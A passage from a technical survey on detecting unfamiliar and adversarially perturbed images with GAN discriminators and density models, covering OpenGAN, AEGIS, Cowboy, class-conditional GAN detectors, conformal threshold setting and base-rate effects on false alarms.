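$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\big|\alpha - D(G(z_i))\big| \;+\; \beta\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|G(z_i)-\mu\|_2\right)^{-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the generated samples. The first part is lowest when every sample scores exactly $\alpha$, a value between 0 and 1 that stands for the edge of the data. The second part pushes samples away from their mean, because otherwise they can bunch up at one point on the edge. The discriminator trains on the standard loss, but generated samples carry a weight $\gamma \le 1$, so it gives priority to accepting real data.

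Pushing samples away from their mean doesn't guarantee that they surround the data. If half the samples are at one point on a circle and half are at the opposite point, their average distance from their mean is the same as if they were spread evenly around the circle. Surrounding the data is harder when it forms several clusters. The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes a later method that gives each cluster its own generator.

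The settings also affect how many real images the discriminator wrongly rejects. The best discriminator under this loss is $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+\gamma p_g)$. If every generated sample scores $\alpha$, then $p_{\text{data}} = \frac{\alpha\gamma}{1-\alpha}\,p_g$ wherever the generator has samples. Integrating over that region gives its share of the real data, $\alpha\gamma/(1-\alpha)$. This share is 1.1% with the paper's MNIST settings, $\alpha=\gamma=0.1$. With its CIFAR-10 settings, $\alpha=\gamma=0.5$, the share is 50%, so a threshold just above $\alpha$ would flag half of all legitimate images.

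In practice, training did not reach this equilibrium on CIFAR-10, and the generated images' scores spread over the whole range. Ngo and colleagues held out one class at a time and report an AUROC of at least 0.60 for every class. That is still weak, although it beat the other methods they tried on all but one class. When they held out ships, the ships scored 0.521 on average, while legitimate images of aeroplanes scored 0.505. The method did better on MNIST. On a two-dimensional Gaussian, it drew a tight ring around the data, but with poor settings the generated points collapsed into one small region and the discriminator accepted most of the space.

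### Real outliers mixed with generated ones

A detector trained only on real outliers instead may learn to recognise only those outliers. Lee and colleagues added an "outlier" class to a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it on images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.998 for other house numbers but 0.052 for the small photographs in Tiny ImageNet. For random noise it was 0.001, meaning the detector almost always scored a noise image as more legitimate than a CIFAR-10 image.

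OpenGAN, the method that Kong and Ramanan propose, trains the discriminator to reject both real outliers and generated samples:

$$\max_D \min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{out}}}[\log(1-D(x))] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The generated samples are there to fill gaps that the collected outliers leave. The real outliers, in turn, protect against a generator that becomes too good. If $p_g$ matches $p_{\text{data}}$, the best discriminator is

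$$D^*(x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_G+\lambda_o\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{data}}(x)},$$

which still ranks inputs by the ratio of real data to real outliers. Without the outlier term it would be constant. This protection extends only to regions where the outliers have samples.

Real outliers are also useful for choosing a checkpoint. Kong and Ramanan save copies of the discriminator throughout training, test each on a validation set of legitimate images and outliers, and keep the best. This works even if the training loss includes no outliers. They call the version trained without outliers OpenGAN-0, which is an ordinary GAN apart from this selection step.

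They also use features instead of pixels, passing each image through an already trained classifier and taking the 512 numbers in its second-to-last layer. The generator then produces vectors of 512 numbers, which is much easier than producing a convincing photograph. The classifier's features also already separate many kinds of object. The discriminator and generator are only about 2 MB each.

Kong and Ramanan tested whether the detector generalises by using Tiny ImageNet as legitimate data and taking outliers from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The table shows the average AUROC over the twelve pairings in which the outliers available during training and the test outliers came from different datasets.

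| What the discriminator rejects | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Real outliers only | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Generated samples only, with outliers choosing the checkpoint | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A pixel discriminator trained only on real outliers did no better than guessing on new kinds of outliers. Generated samples account for most of the improvement. For discriminators that used features instead of pixels, adding real outliers to the loss made no difference. Some failures are not visible in the averages, such as an AUROC of 0.55 on MNIST for a pixel discriminator selected with CIFAR-10 outliers.

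Real outliers mattered much more when Kong and Ramanan looked for unfamiliar objects within Cityscapes scenes. A discriminator trained on features reached an AUROC of 0.709 with generated samples alone, 0.861 with real outliers alone, and 0.885 with both. The training and test outliers came from the same collection, so the training outliers were a good guide to those in the test.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods under common rules, and OpenGAN did far worse there. With CIFAR-10 as legitimate data, its AUROC was 0.537 on outliers that resemble CIFAR-10 and 0.546 on very different ones. The classifier's highest class probability, which needs no extra network, reached 0.880 and 0.907. OpenGAN's results on the very different outliers also had a standard deviation of 0.155 across three training runs. Zhang and colleagues grouped OpenGAN with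 methods that do not train on outliers, so they probably tested OpenGAN-0. They also list it among the methods whose creators used test images to choose settings. That does not explain the results in the table above, because the test outliers there came from different datasets.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) reports much better results on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC over eight outlier datasets of 0.971 on features and 0.818 on pixels. But these tests followed OpenGAN's own procedure, which leaves the discriminator in training mode during testing. In that mode, batch normalisation lets information leak between the inputs in a batch, which may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results. A detector that has to score inputs one at a time can't benefit from this leak, so anyone who builds on OpenGAN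 should test it with the normalisation statistics fixed.

These results all concern unfamiliar images, and Kong and Ramanan left adversarial perturbations to future work. The classifier computes its answer from the features alone, so an attack must change them to succeed. Noise that leaves the features unchanged is harmless, and a feature detector is less likely than a pixel detector to flag it. But a successful attack pushes the features towards those of another legitimate class, which the discriminator has learned to accept. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that OpenGAN's AUROC collapses when an attacker targets the detector, and they built an adversarially trained successor.

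### Attacked images

A discriminator meant to detect attacked images can train on them directly. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) uses 100,000 clean images from Tiny ImageNet and 100,000 attacked ones. Its discriminator sorts inputs into six categories, one for clean images and one for each of five kinds of attack. The attacks are FGSM, PGD, patch attacks (which alter one small area), geometric attacks (which rotate or warp the image) and functional attacks (which alter properties such as texture). The discriminator minimises ordinary cross-entropy, the average of $-\log D_k(x)$, where $D_k(x)$ is the probability it assigns to the correct category $k$.

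This is a supervised attack recogniser, not a density estimate. Its output depends on how clean images differ from these five kinds of attack, so a low "clean" probability does not mean that an image is improbable. The paper mentions a generator, but none of the six categories is for generated images.

A recogniser can detect the attacks it was trained on almost perfectly and still miss others, as the idealised images with pixel noise of 0.05 show. Suppose that every attack adds the same pattern $\delta$, perpendicular to the manifold, with a change of 1/255 in every pixel. At that size, the exact density gave an AUROC of only 0.57. A discriminator trained on clean and attacked images has the optimal logit $-x\cdot\delta/\sigma^2$ plus a constant, which falls as an image contains more of the pattern, and its AUROC is 0.999. Against an equally large pattern at right angles to $\delta$, its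 AUROC is 0.5. If the attacker subtracts $\delta$ instead of adding it, attacked images score as more legitimate than clean ones and the AUROC falls to 0.001. Real attacks differ from image to image, so a real recogniser learns a family of patterns, but it has the same weakness outside that family.

AEGIS uses the discriminator as one part of a larger pipeline, which also makes ten altered copies of each input, for example by flipping or blurring it, and measures how much the classifier's predictions and internal features change. A final classifier uses five such measurements to classify the input as clean or attacked. The full pipeline reached an AUROC of 0.921, against 0.875 without the discriminator and 0.802 for a baseline with no defence. On its own, the discriminator caught 89.6% of attacked images and wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean ones.

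It is hard to tell how the discriminator contributes to the improvement. The text describes it as a filter, but in the published algorithm the final decision depends only on the five measurements.

The pipeline did worse on attacks that were absent from training, though it did not fail:

| Attack | In the discriminator's training? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | 0.961 |
| PGD | Yes | 0.942 |
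| Geometric | Yes | 0.883 |
| PGD combined with rotation and scaling | Only the separate parts | 0.865 |
| AutoAttack, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool | No | about 0.84–0.86 |

The combined attack is a fairly weak test of performance on new attacks, since the discriminator was trained on both PGD and geometric attacks. The figures for AutoAttack, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool are more informative, but Boughdiri and colleagues give them in a single sentence without details. They also tested FGSM and PGD images made to fool a different classifier and got AUROCs between 0.882 and 0.912. All of these results are for the whole pipeline, so they do not show how well the discriminator alone handles a new attack.

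Boughdiri and colleagues report no attack on the detector itself. They assume the attacker has full access to the classifier, but their attacks are not designed to raise the discriminator's "clean" probability or keep the predictions stable across altered copies. They name adaptive attacks as a remaining risk.

### Matching the rejected examples to the threat

For detecting unfamiliar objects, the most useful examples to reject are real outliers from as many sources as possible. A simple way to use them is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about them. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, outlier exposure reached AUROCs of 0.948 and 0.960 on CIFAR-10, far above OpenGAN. An OpenGAN-style discriminator on features is worth trying if the available outliers cover only a few kinds, but it should outperform both outlier exposure and the classifier's highest class probability on outliers from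 new sources.

If no outliers are available, an ordinary GAN discriminator is a poor choice because there is no way to tell which checkpoint to keep. Perturbing real examples is a more reliable way to produce negative examples around the data than training a generator to find the boundary of the data. It also suits detecting small adversarial perturbations of unknown type, provided that the training perturbations are about as small as the attacker's and point in many directions.

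A supervised recogniser is suited to detecting attackers who use known tools without adapting them, such as someone running published attack code. It needs new training examples as new attacks appear. Its builder should test it on whole families of attack left out of training, as well as on new images altered by familiar attacks.

If the attacker knows the detector, the rejected examples have to include images optimised to raise the detector's score, not just images made to fool the classifier. The attacks have to be remade as the detector changes.

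## Scoring an input and setting the threshold

Turning a trained discriminator into a detector requires choosing which number to compute for each input, where to set the threshold, and what to do with inputs that score below it. Published systems differ in these choices, and at least two use thresholds that would cause problems in practice.

### An unmodified discriminator

Cowboy, the detector that Santhanam and Grnarova built, is the simplest case. They trained an ordinary GAN on real images, left its discriminator as it was, and used the output probability $D(x)$ as the score. The detector relies on two claims:

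- Every real image scores close to 1. For some small $\delta$, all of them have $D(x) \ge 1-\delta$.
- An image altered by a common attack scores far below 1.

The claim about real images can hold only while the generator is imperfect, because the optimal discriminator against a perfect generator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The claim about attacks doesn't follow from training, because a discriminator can give high scores far from any data, as Santhanam and Grnarova saw in their plot of the two clouds of points. They therefore tested this claim by experiment.

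The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with five attacks on a simple classifier for each dataset. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM), a variant of BIM with momentum (MIM), and the virtual adversary method (VAM), which looks for the direction in which the classifier's output probabilities change most. The GANs were plain convolutional networks, with no batch normalisation, no tuning and no tricks to stabilise training.

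On all four datasets and under all five attacks, the attacked images tended to score lower than the originals, and the lowest scores tended to come from attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, some real images also scored low, many of them containing patches and unnatural-looking artefacts. The results are given as plots of score distributions, without AUROCs or detection rates, so they show the direction of the effect but not how many attacks a usable threshold would catch.

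The choice of checkpoint mattered less for detecting adversarial inputs than for detecting unfamiliar objects, where Kong and Ramanan found that it decided the result. On SVHN under FGSM, the average scores of real and attacked images already differed early in training. A difference in averages is a weak test, though, because the two distributions can still overlap heavily.

To set the threshold, Santhanam and Grnarova propose attacking images from the dataset with any convenient method, such as FGSM, and using the attacked images' average score. If the scores are spread evenly around that average, half of the attacked images score above it and go undetected. Setting the threshold at the highest attacked score would catch them all, but a single unusual image could raise it into the range of legitimate scores. They suggest a generalised average that can take any value between the mean and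 the maximum.

None of these options uses the scores of clean images, so the builder can't tell how many legitimate inputs the detector will flag. The threshold also depends on which attack is used to set it. Santhanam and Grnarova argue that any attack works, because attacks that move images into the same region produce similar scores, but their plots show that images from milder attacks score higher. On CIFAR-10, FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.30, while VAM, the milder attack, cut it only to 0.45. A threshold at the average FGSM score would therefore probably miss more than half of the VAM images.

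### Cleaning a flagged image

Cowboy tries to repair an image that it has flagged. It looks for an image that the generator can produce, that resembles the input, and that the discriminator accepts as real. Santhanam and Grnarova treat the resemblance as a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ centred on the input $x$, treat $D(G(z))$ as the probability that the repaired image is real, and assume that the two are independent. Maximising the logarithm of their product is the same as minimising

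$$\frac{\|x-G(z)\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log D(G(z)).$$

Increasing $\sigma$ shifts the priority from copying the input exactly to producing a realistic image, even if it looks less like the input. The procedure starts from random noise $z$, takes 5,000 gradient steps to minimise this expression with both networks fixed, and passes the resulting $G(z)$ to the classifier.

Defense-GAN, an earlier method, uses only the squared error, so comparing the two methods shows how much the discriminator contributes. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on attacked images. Its accuracy on clean images was 0.97 for MNIST and 0.78 for CIFAR-10.

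| Attack | MNIST, no cleaning | MNIST, Defense-GAN | MNIST, Cowboy | CIFAR-10, no cleaning | CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN | CIFAR-10, Cowboy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| BIM | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| MIM | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| VAM | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

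Most of the recovery comes from the generator. Across the four datasets, the discriminator's term added 0 to 13 percentage points, about 5 on average. Cleaning can also lower accuracy, as it did on Fashion-MNIST under VAM, where accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.34.

On MNIST, BIM and PGD each cut accuracy to 0.02, but cleaning restored it to 0.81 after PGD and only to 0.15 after BIM. This gap is odd because the two algorithms are nearly the same. It probably comes from settings such as the perturbation budget or the number of steps. If so, the 0.81 may not hold for other configurations of PGD.

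### Does the image fit its predicted class?

An attacked photograph of a cat can look entirely real and still be suspicious because the classifier has labelled it a dog. Cowboy's score can't detect this mismatch because it doesn't depend on the classifier's label. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) presents a detector that uses the label.

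They used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator receives a class label together with the random noise. Its discriminator has a second output, $p_D(c\mid x)$, the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $c$. Both networks train to make this second output correct, while competing as usual over real and generated images. For an input that the protected classifier assigns to class $\hat{c}$, the detector can compute three statistics:

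- $D(x)$, the probability that the image is real
- $p_D(\hat{c}\mid x)$, the probability that the discriminator gives to the classifier's answer
- $\min_z \|x-G(z\mid\hat{c})\|^2$, the squared error of the closest image of class $\hat{c}$ that the generator can make

Wang and colleagues combined them in different ways. The discriminator version assumes that the two probabilities are independent and adds their logarithms:

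$$S_d = \log D(x) + \log p_D(\hat{c}\mid x).$$

This score falls if either probability is low. When both are 0.9, the score is −0.21. If an attack leaves $D(x)$ at 0.9 but the discriminator gives the classifier's answer a probability of only 0.01, the score is −4.7. The generator version uses the reconstruction error alone. The full version fits a three-dimensional Gaussian to all the statistics on clean images and flags inputs that are improbable under it.

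The attacks were FGSM and two versions of Carlini–Wagner, all of them aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. The low-confidence version stops as soon as the wrong class barely wins, and the high-confidence version continues until its probability exceeds 90%. Wang and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates below 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over the range, which is 0.10 for guessing. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

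| Detector | Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | Carlini–Wagner, low confidence | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN, discriminator only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| AC-GAN, all three statistics | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| AC-GAN, generator only | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| f-AnoGAN (a GAN detector without classes) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Class distance (Lee and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

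On CIFAR-10, the generator's reconstruction error was no better than guessing because the generator could not reproduce even clean photographs, and adding this error to the other statistics made the detector worse. On MNIST, where the generator reconstructs digits well, the full version was about as good as the discriminator alone. *SAGEGAN* (2026), a malware detector that takes images as input, adds reconstruction error and an inverted discriminator logit with equal weights. The CIFAR-10 results are a reason to test each score separately before combining them.

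Scoring with the generator is also slow. Searching for the best $z$ took 12.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while one pass through the discriminator took 0.002 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the discriminator version's average detection rate fell to between 0.75 and 0.79, still higher than that of the other methods tested on that dataset.

It is unclear how much of the detector's success comes from the GAN. The term $p_D(\hat{c}\mid x)$ measures how strongly a second classifier agrees with the first, and Wang and colleagues give no results for either term of $S_d$ on its own. Their experiment on correcting labels suggests that this agreement term contributes a great deal. For each Carlini–Wagner image that the detector caught, they took the discriminator's most probable class other than $\hat{c}$. On CIFAR-10 this was the true class 83–84% of the time, compared with 33–38%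 when Defense-GAN cleaned the image first and the classifier then chose its most probable class other than $\hat{c}$. (On MNIST, Defense-GAN did slightly better, at 93% compared with 88–90%.) A discriminator that classifies attacked images this well will usually give the wrong class a low probability, whatever it has learned about density.

The tests also used only clean images that the classifier labeled correctly, whereas a deployed detector would also see clean images that the classifier mislabels. For these, $p_D(\hat{c}\mid x)$ is probably low, so the detector is likely to flag them. The classifier mislabels about 7% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 39% of clean Tiny ImageNet images, so the true false positive rate on Tiny ImageNet could be much higher than the test implies. A builder who is content to flag mistakes as well as attacks should still count those mistakes when setting the threshold.

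Wang and colleagues also tried the detector on the classifier's internal features. It did slightly worse with first-layer features than with pixels. In the last layer before the output, cat images that an attack had caused the classifier to label as dogs had features very close to those of real dogs. OpenGAN detected unfamiliar objects best using late features, so a builder who wants to catch both adversarial inputs and unfamiliar objects may need one score from near the network's input and another from near its output.

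These attackers knew the classifier but not the detector, and they almost never fooled both when the detector's false positive rate was 14%. An attacker who also targeted the detector could get any image past it by changing the image enough.

### One discriminator per class

If there are few enough classes, each can have its own discriminator. Smutny (2025) trained a separate GAN on 1,000 MNIST images of each digit and used its discriminator to screen images labeled as that digit. The aim was to check training data rather than the inputs of a finished classifier, because images collected from the internet may be mislabeled, or altered by an attacker to corrupt models trained on them.

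Each discriminator had a linear output and returned a logit. With a probability output, most images had scored about 0.99 whether their labels were right or wrong, so the scores were too close together to set a threshold. The two outputs rank inputs identically in theory, but in single-precision arithmetic the probability for any logit above about 17 rounds to exactly 1. Detectors should therefore store and compare logits.

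To test for wrong labels, Smutny used each digit's discriminator to score 500 images of that digit and 4,500 of other digits. The discriminator for 0 clearly separated zeros from other digits. Most of the others, such as the one for 5, separated their digit less cleanly. The one for 4 failed, giving 1s and 9s higher scores than 4s. The cause is probably the same as for Haloui and colleagues' critic and its held-out zeros, since a generator trained on 4s is unlikely to produce 1s or 9s.

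The discriminators did better on altered images of the right digit. Smutny set each threshold at the average score of a separate group of clean images and tested the discriminators on 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered images. Every discriminator detected all the altered images once the change reached 0.2 or 0.3 of the pixel range. With the threshold at zero, they detected few if any until the change reached 0.1.

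A change of 0.2 is more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A threshold at the average clean score also flags about half of all clean images. Smutny accepts many false alarms because a person can review the flagged images, while a missed adversarial image may damage the classifier. With a large collection, that person would have to review about half the images. Discarding the flagged images would be worse, because they include unusual but legitimate digits, and Smutny warns that overusing the filter can leave too little variety to train on.

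### A threshold from clean images

It is more common to choose what share of legitimate inputs the detector may flag and set the threshold to match. The idealised example below compares this with using the two averages. In it, clean scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and attacks lower the average score by some gap without changing the spread. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the share of attacks caught.

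| Threshold | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attacked score (Cowboy) | 16%, 50% | 2.3%, 50% | 0.1%, 50% |
| Average clean score (Smutny) | 50%, 84% | 50%, 98% | 50%, 99.9% |
| Lowest 5% of clean scores | 5%, 26% | 5%, 64% | 5%, 91% |

Cowboy's threshold misses half the attacks even when clean and adversarial scores are far enough apart to catch nearly all of them. With a threshold that flags the lowest 5% of clean scores, a better detector catches more attacks while the number of false alarms stays the same.

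Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give an exact procedure for this. Their scores run the other way, so the steps below are reversed to match a score that is higher for real data:

1. Set aside $n$ clean inputs that played no part in training, and score them.
2. Choose the largest acceptable false positive rate, $\alpha$.
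3. Let $k$ be $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down, and use the $k$-th lowest clean score as the threshold.
4. Flag any new input that scores below it.

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, so $k = 10$. If a new input comes from the same source as the $n$ clean ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ possible ranks. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks among the lowest $k$, which has probability $k/(n+1) \le \alpha$. This bound holds regardless of the distribution of scores or the quality of the discriminator.

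The same calculation can give each input a p-value instead of a yes or no. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define it as

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of clean scores at or below } s(x)}{n+1}.$$

Flagging an input when $u(x) \le \alpha$ is the same rule as before, but p-values, unlike raw scores, have the same meaning for every discriminator. They also make it easy to flag suspiciously high scores, such as those a Wasserstein critic can give to extreme outliers, by allotting $\alpha/2$ to each end of the ranking.

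Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of clean inputs, but a builder has only one set. For a particular set, the true false positive rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 inputs, which keeps the true rate between roughly 8% and 12% when the target is 10%. When the target is 1%, the same number gives the true rate a 90% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.6%, a wider range relative to the target. Using 10,000 inputs narrows it to about 0.84–1.17%. A builder who has only 1,000 inputs and must stay under 1% can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth, which succeeds with about 97% probability.

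The clean inputs used to set the threshold have to be new to the discriminator, because it can memorise its training images and score them too high. The threshold would then be too high as well, and the detector would flag too many legitimate inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured a similar mismatch in 96 combinations of image, text and document data, though its detectors used features from trained networks, not GANs. When the target was to flag 10% of legitimate inputs, thresholds set on training data flagged 19.4% of legitimate test inputs, while thresholds set on held-out test data flagged 10.0%. Correcting for a shift in the average features didn't help, because the test data differed mainly in spread.

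An overall false positive rate can also hide large differences between classes. A detector that flags 10% of clean ship images and no others has an overall rate of 1% if one image in ten is a ship. Angelopoulos and Bates prevent this by running the procedure separately for each group. A detector can group inputs by the classifier's predicted class, which is available when it scores them. Each class then needs its own clean inputs, so ten classes with 1,000 each would use up the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

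If legitimate inputs change after deployment, for example because a camera is now used in different light, the guarantee no longer holds. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using a moving window of recent clean scores or giving older scores less weight. Someone has to confirm that the recent inputs are clean, because Balachandran proves that unlabelled data alone isn't always enough to distinguish a harmless change from an influx of outliers. Relying on the detector to label its own inputs is risky. Balachandran tested detectors that kept adding the inputs they scored as most suspicious to a collection of outliers and compared new inputs with that collection. When outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, legitimate inputs came to make up more than 90% of the collection, and the average AUROC fell by 0.163.

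Clean data are enough to control false alarms, but they can't be used to estimate how many attacks the detector will miss. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) makes this point about OOD inputs, where balancing false alarms against misses requires examples of the outliers. A discriminator that gives random scores can be held to a 1% false positive rate just as well as a good one, but it will catch only 1% of attacks. Cowboy uses attacked images to set its threshold, but they are better kept for measuring detection after the threshold is fixed.

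*SAGEGAN* sets its threshold using labelled clean and adversarial examples from a validation set, separate from the test data, and keeps that threshold fixed for every later test. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists tuning the threshold on the test data among the common mistakes in the field, since a deployed system can't tune its threshold on inputs it has not yet seen.

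### How many alarms are real

Whether a false positive rate of 1% is low enough depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of legitimate inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate inputs, so only about 1 in 100 of its 10,098 alarms is an attack.

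In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When attacks are rare, the first term in the denominator is tiny, so the result depends mainly on $f$. Raising $d$ from 99% to 100% would add one real alarm to the 99 and remove none of the 9,999 false ones. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* concludes that the false alarm rate also limits the performance of systems that monitor computer networks.

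The next table applies the formula to three detectors. The middle column uses the AEGIS discriminator of Boughdiri and colleagues, which has a detection rate of 89.6% and a false positive rate of 3.8%. The last column uses the 99% detector with its threshold lowered until it flags only 0.01% of legitimate inputs. It then catches 82% of attacks, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread.

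| Share of inputs that are attacks | 99% detection, 1% false positives | AEGIS discriminator | 82% detection, 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% real | 96% real | over 99.9% real |
| 1 in 100 | 50% real | 19% real | 99% real |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% real | 0.2% real | 45% real |

Tests with equal numbers of clean and attacked images correspond to the top row and hide the problem. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting the share of alarms that are real alongside the share of attacks caught, and computing the area under the ROC curve only over false positive rates that the application could tolerate. Wang and colleagues' cut-off of 20% helps, but it is still far too high when attacks are rare.

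Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% also takes much more clean data. The procedure needs at least 9,999 held-out inputs to use the lowest score as the threshold, and about 100,000 to use the tenth-lowest. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so published experiments on it provide very little evidence about detection at this false positive rate.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to a flagged input. Automatic cleaning spares people from reviewing 10,098 alarms, but it can cause legitimate images to be misclassified. For the 99% detector, which has a 1% false positive rate, the effect can be estimated by assuming that Cowboy's cleaning lowers accuracy on legitimate CIFAR-10 images from 0.78 to 0.56, the best accuracy it achieved on attacked images. Over a million inputs, cleaning would then correct about 47 of the 99 PGD attacks that the detector caught and introduce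 about 2,200 new mistakes.

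## Testing the score on ordinary outliers

No threshold can make a score useful if it ranks unusual inputs above ordinary ones. A builder can check for this without an attack by scoring unaltered images that plainly differ from the training data, such as house numbers, blank images or noise. GAN generators and models that compute density directly often fail this check. Discriminators and critics have had fewer direct tests, with mixed results.

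### Density models that prefer house numbers

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and SVHN's images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Fewer bits mean higher probability, so the model's log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher for the average house number than for the average CIFAR-10 test image. Single-colour images were more probable still, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

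A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (a model that compresses images and reconstructs them) ranked the two datasets the same way. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five flows barely changed it. The effect occurs in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

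Differences in contrast explain much of this. Suppose that another dataset, with distribution $q$, has the same average image $x_0$ as the training data. Approximating the model's log-density by a quadratic around $x_0$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{\text{data}})\right\},$$

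where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of each dataset. If the log-density curves downwards around $x_0$, the dataset that varies less gets the higher average. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less in all three colours. Nalisnick and colleagues also faded images towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose, as the formula predicts.

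### High density is not the same as typical

Even an exact density can mislead in high dimensions. One example is a Gaussian centred on an all-grey image with $n = 3{,}072$ pixel values, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. The grey image has the highest density, but samples almost never resemble it, because nearly all of them lie about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or $55\sigma$, from it. Its log-density is $n/2 = 1{,}536$ nats above that of an average sample, while the standard deviation across samples is only 39 nats. A detector that flags low density would give the grey image the best possible score.

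The region where samples actually fall is called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging density that is unusually high as well as density that is unusually low. Their test takes a batch of $M$ inputs and flags it if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| > \epsilon.$$

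Here $H$ is the model's entropy, estimated as the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training images. The threshold $\epsilon$, which is not an attacker's budget here, is set by resampling held-out clean images.

With a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false positive rate of about 1%, the test detected 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all of the ten-image batches. It detected only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs. For a flow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 images overlapped almost completely, and the test could not separate them.

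Typicality may not be the whole explanation. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) scored images by how far a flow placed them from the shell where its samples should lie. On a CIFAR-10 model, this score had an AUROC of 0.744 for house numbers but only 0.229 for faces. A second score, the average log-likelihood of five flows minus the variance among them, reached 1.000 and 0.997. In theory the second score should also fail, because for a Gaussian it too is highest at the centre. Its success would suggest that part of the problem is error in the learned density, which varies between training runs. But Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) could not reproduce the result.

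### The density that GAN generators learn

The 2018 tests left out GANs because evaluating their likelihood was an open problem. Friedman and Weiss (2025), in *How Useful is the Density Learned by GANs for Computer Vision?*, estimated that likelihood for GANs ranging from the Wasserstein GAN to StyleGAN-XL, one of the best GANs for generating images. They used CIFAR-10, two ImageNet classes, and AFHQ, a collection of animal faces.

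Like Che and colleagues, they added Gaussian noise to the generator's output so that every image has a non-zero density. They set the noise variance to the average squared error with which the generator could reproduce training images, and estimated the resulting average over all noise vectors $z$ by annealed importance sampling. The method starts from vectors drawn from the generator's usual distribution $p_z$ and moves them through a series of distributions

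$$Q_t(z) \propto p_z(z)\,p(x\mid G(z))^{\beta_t},$$

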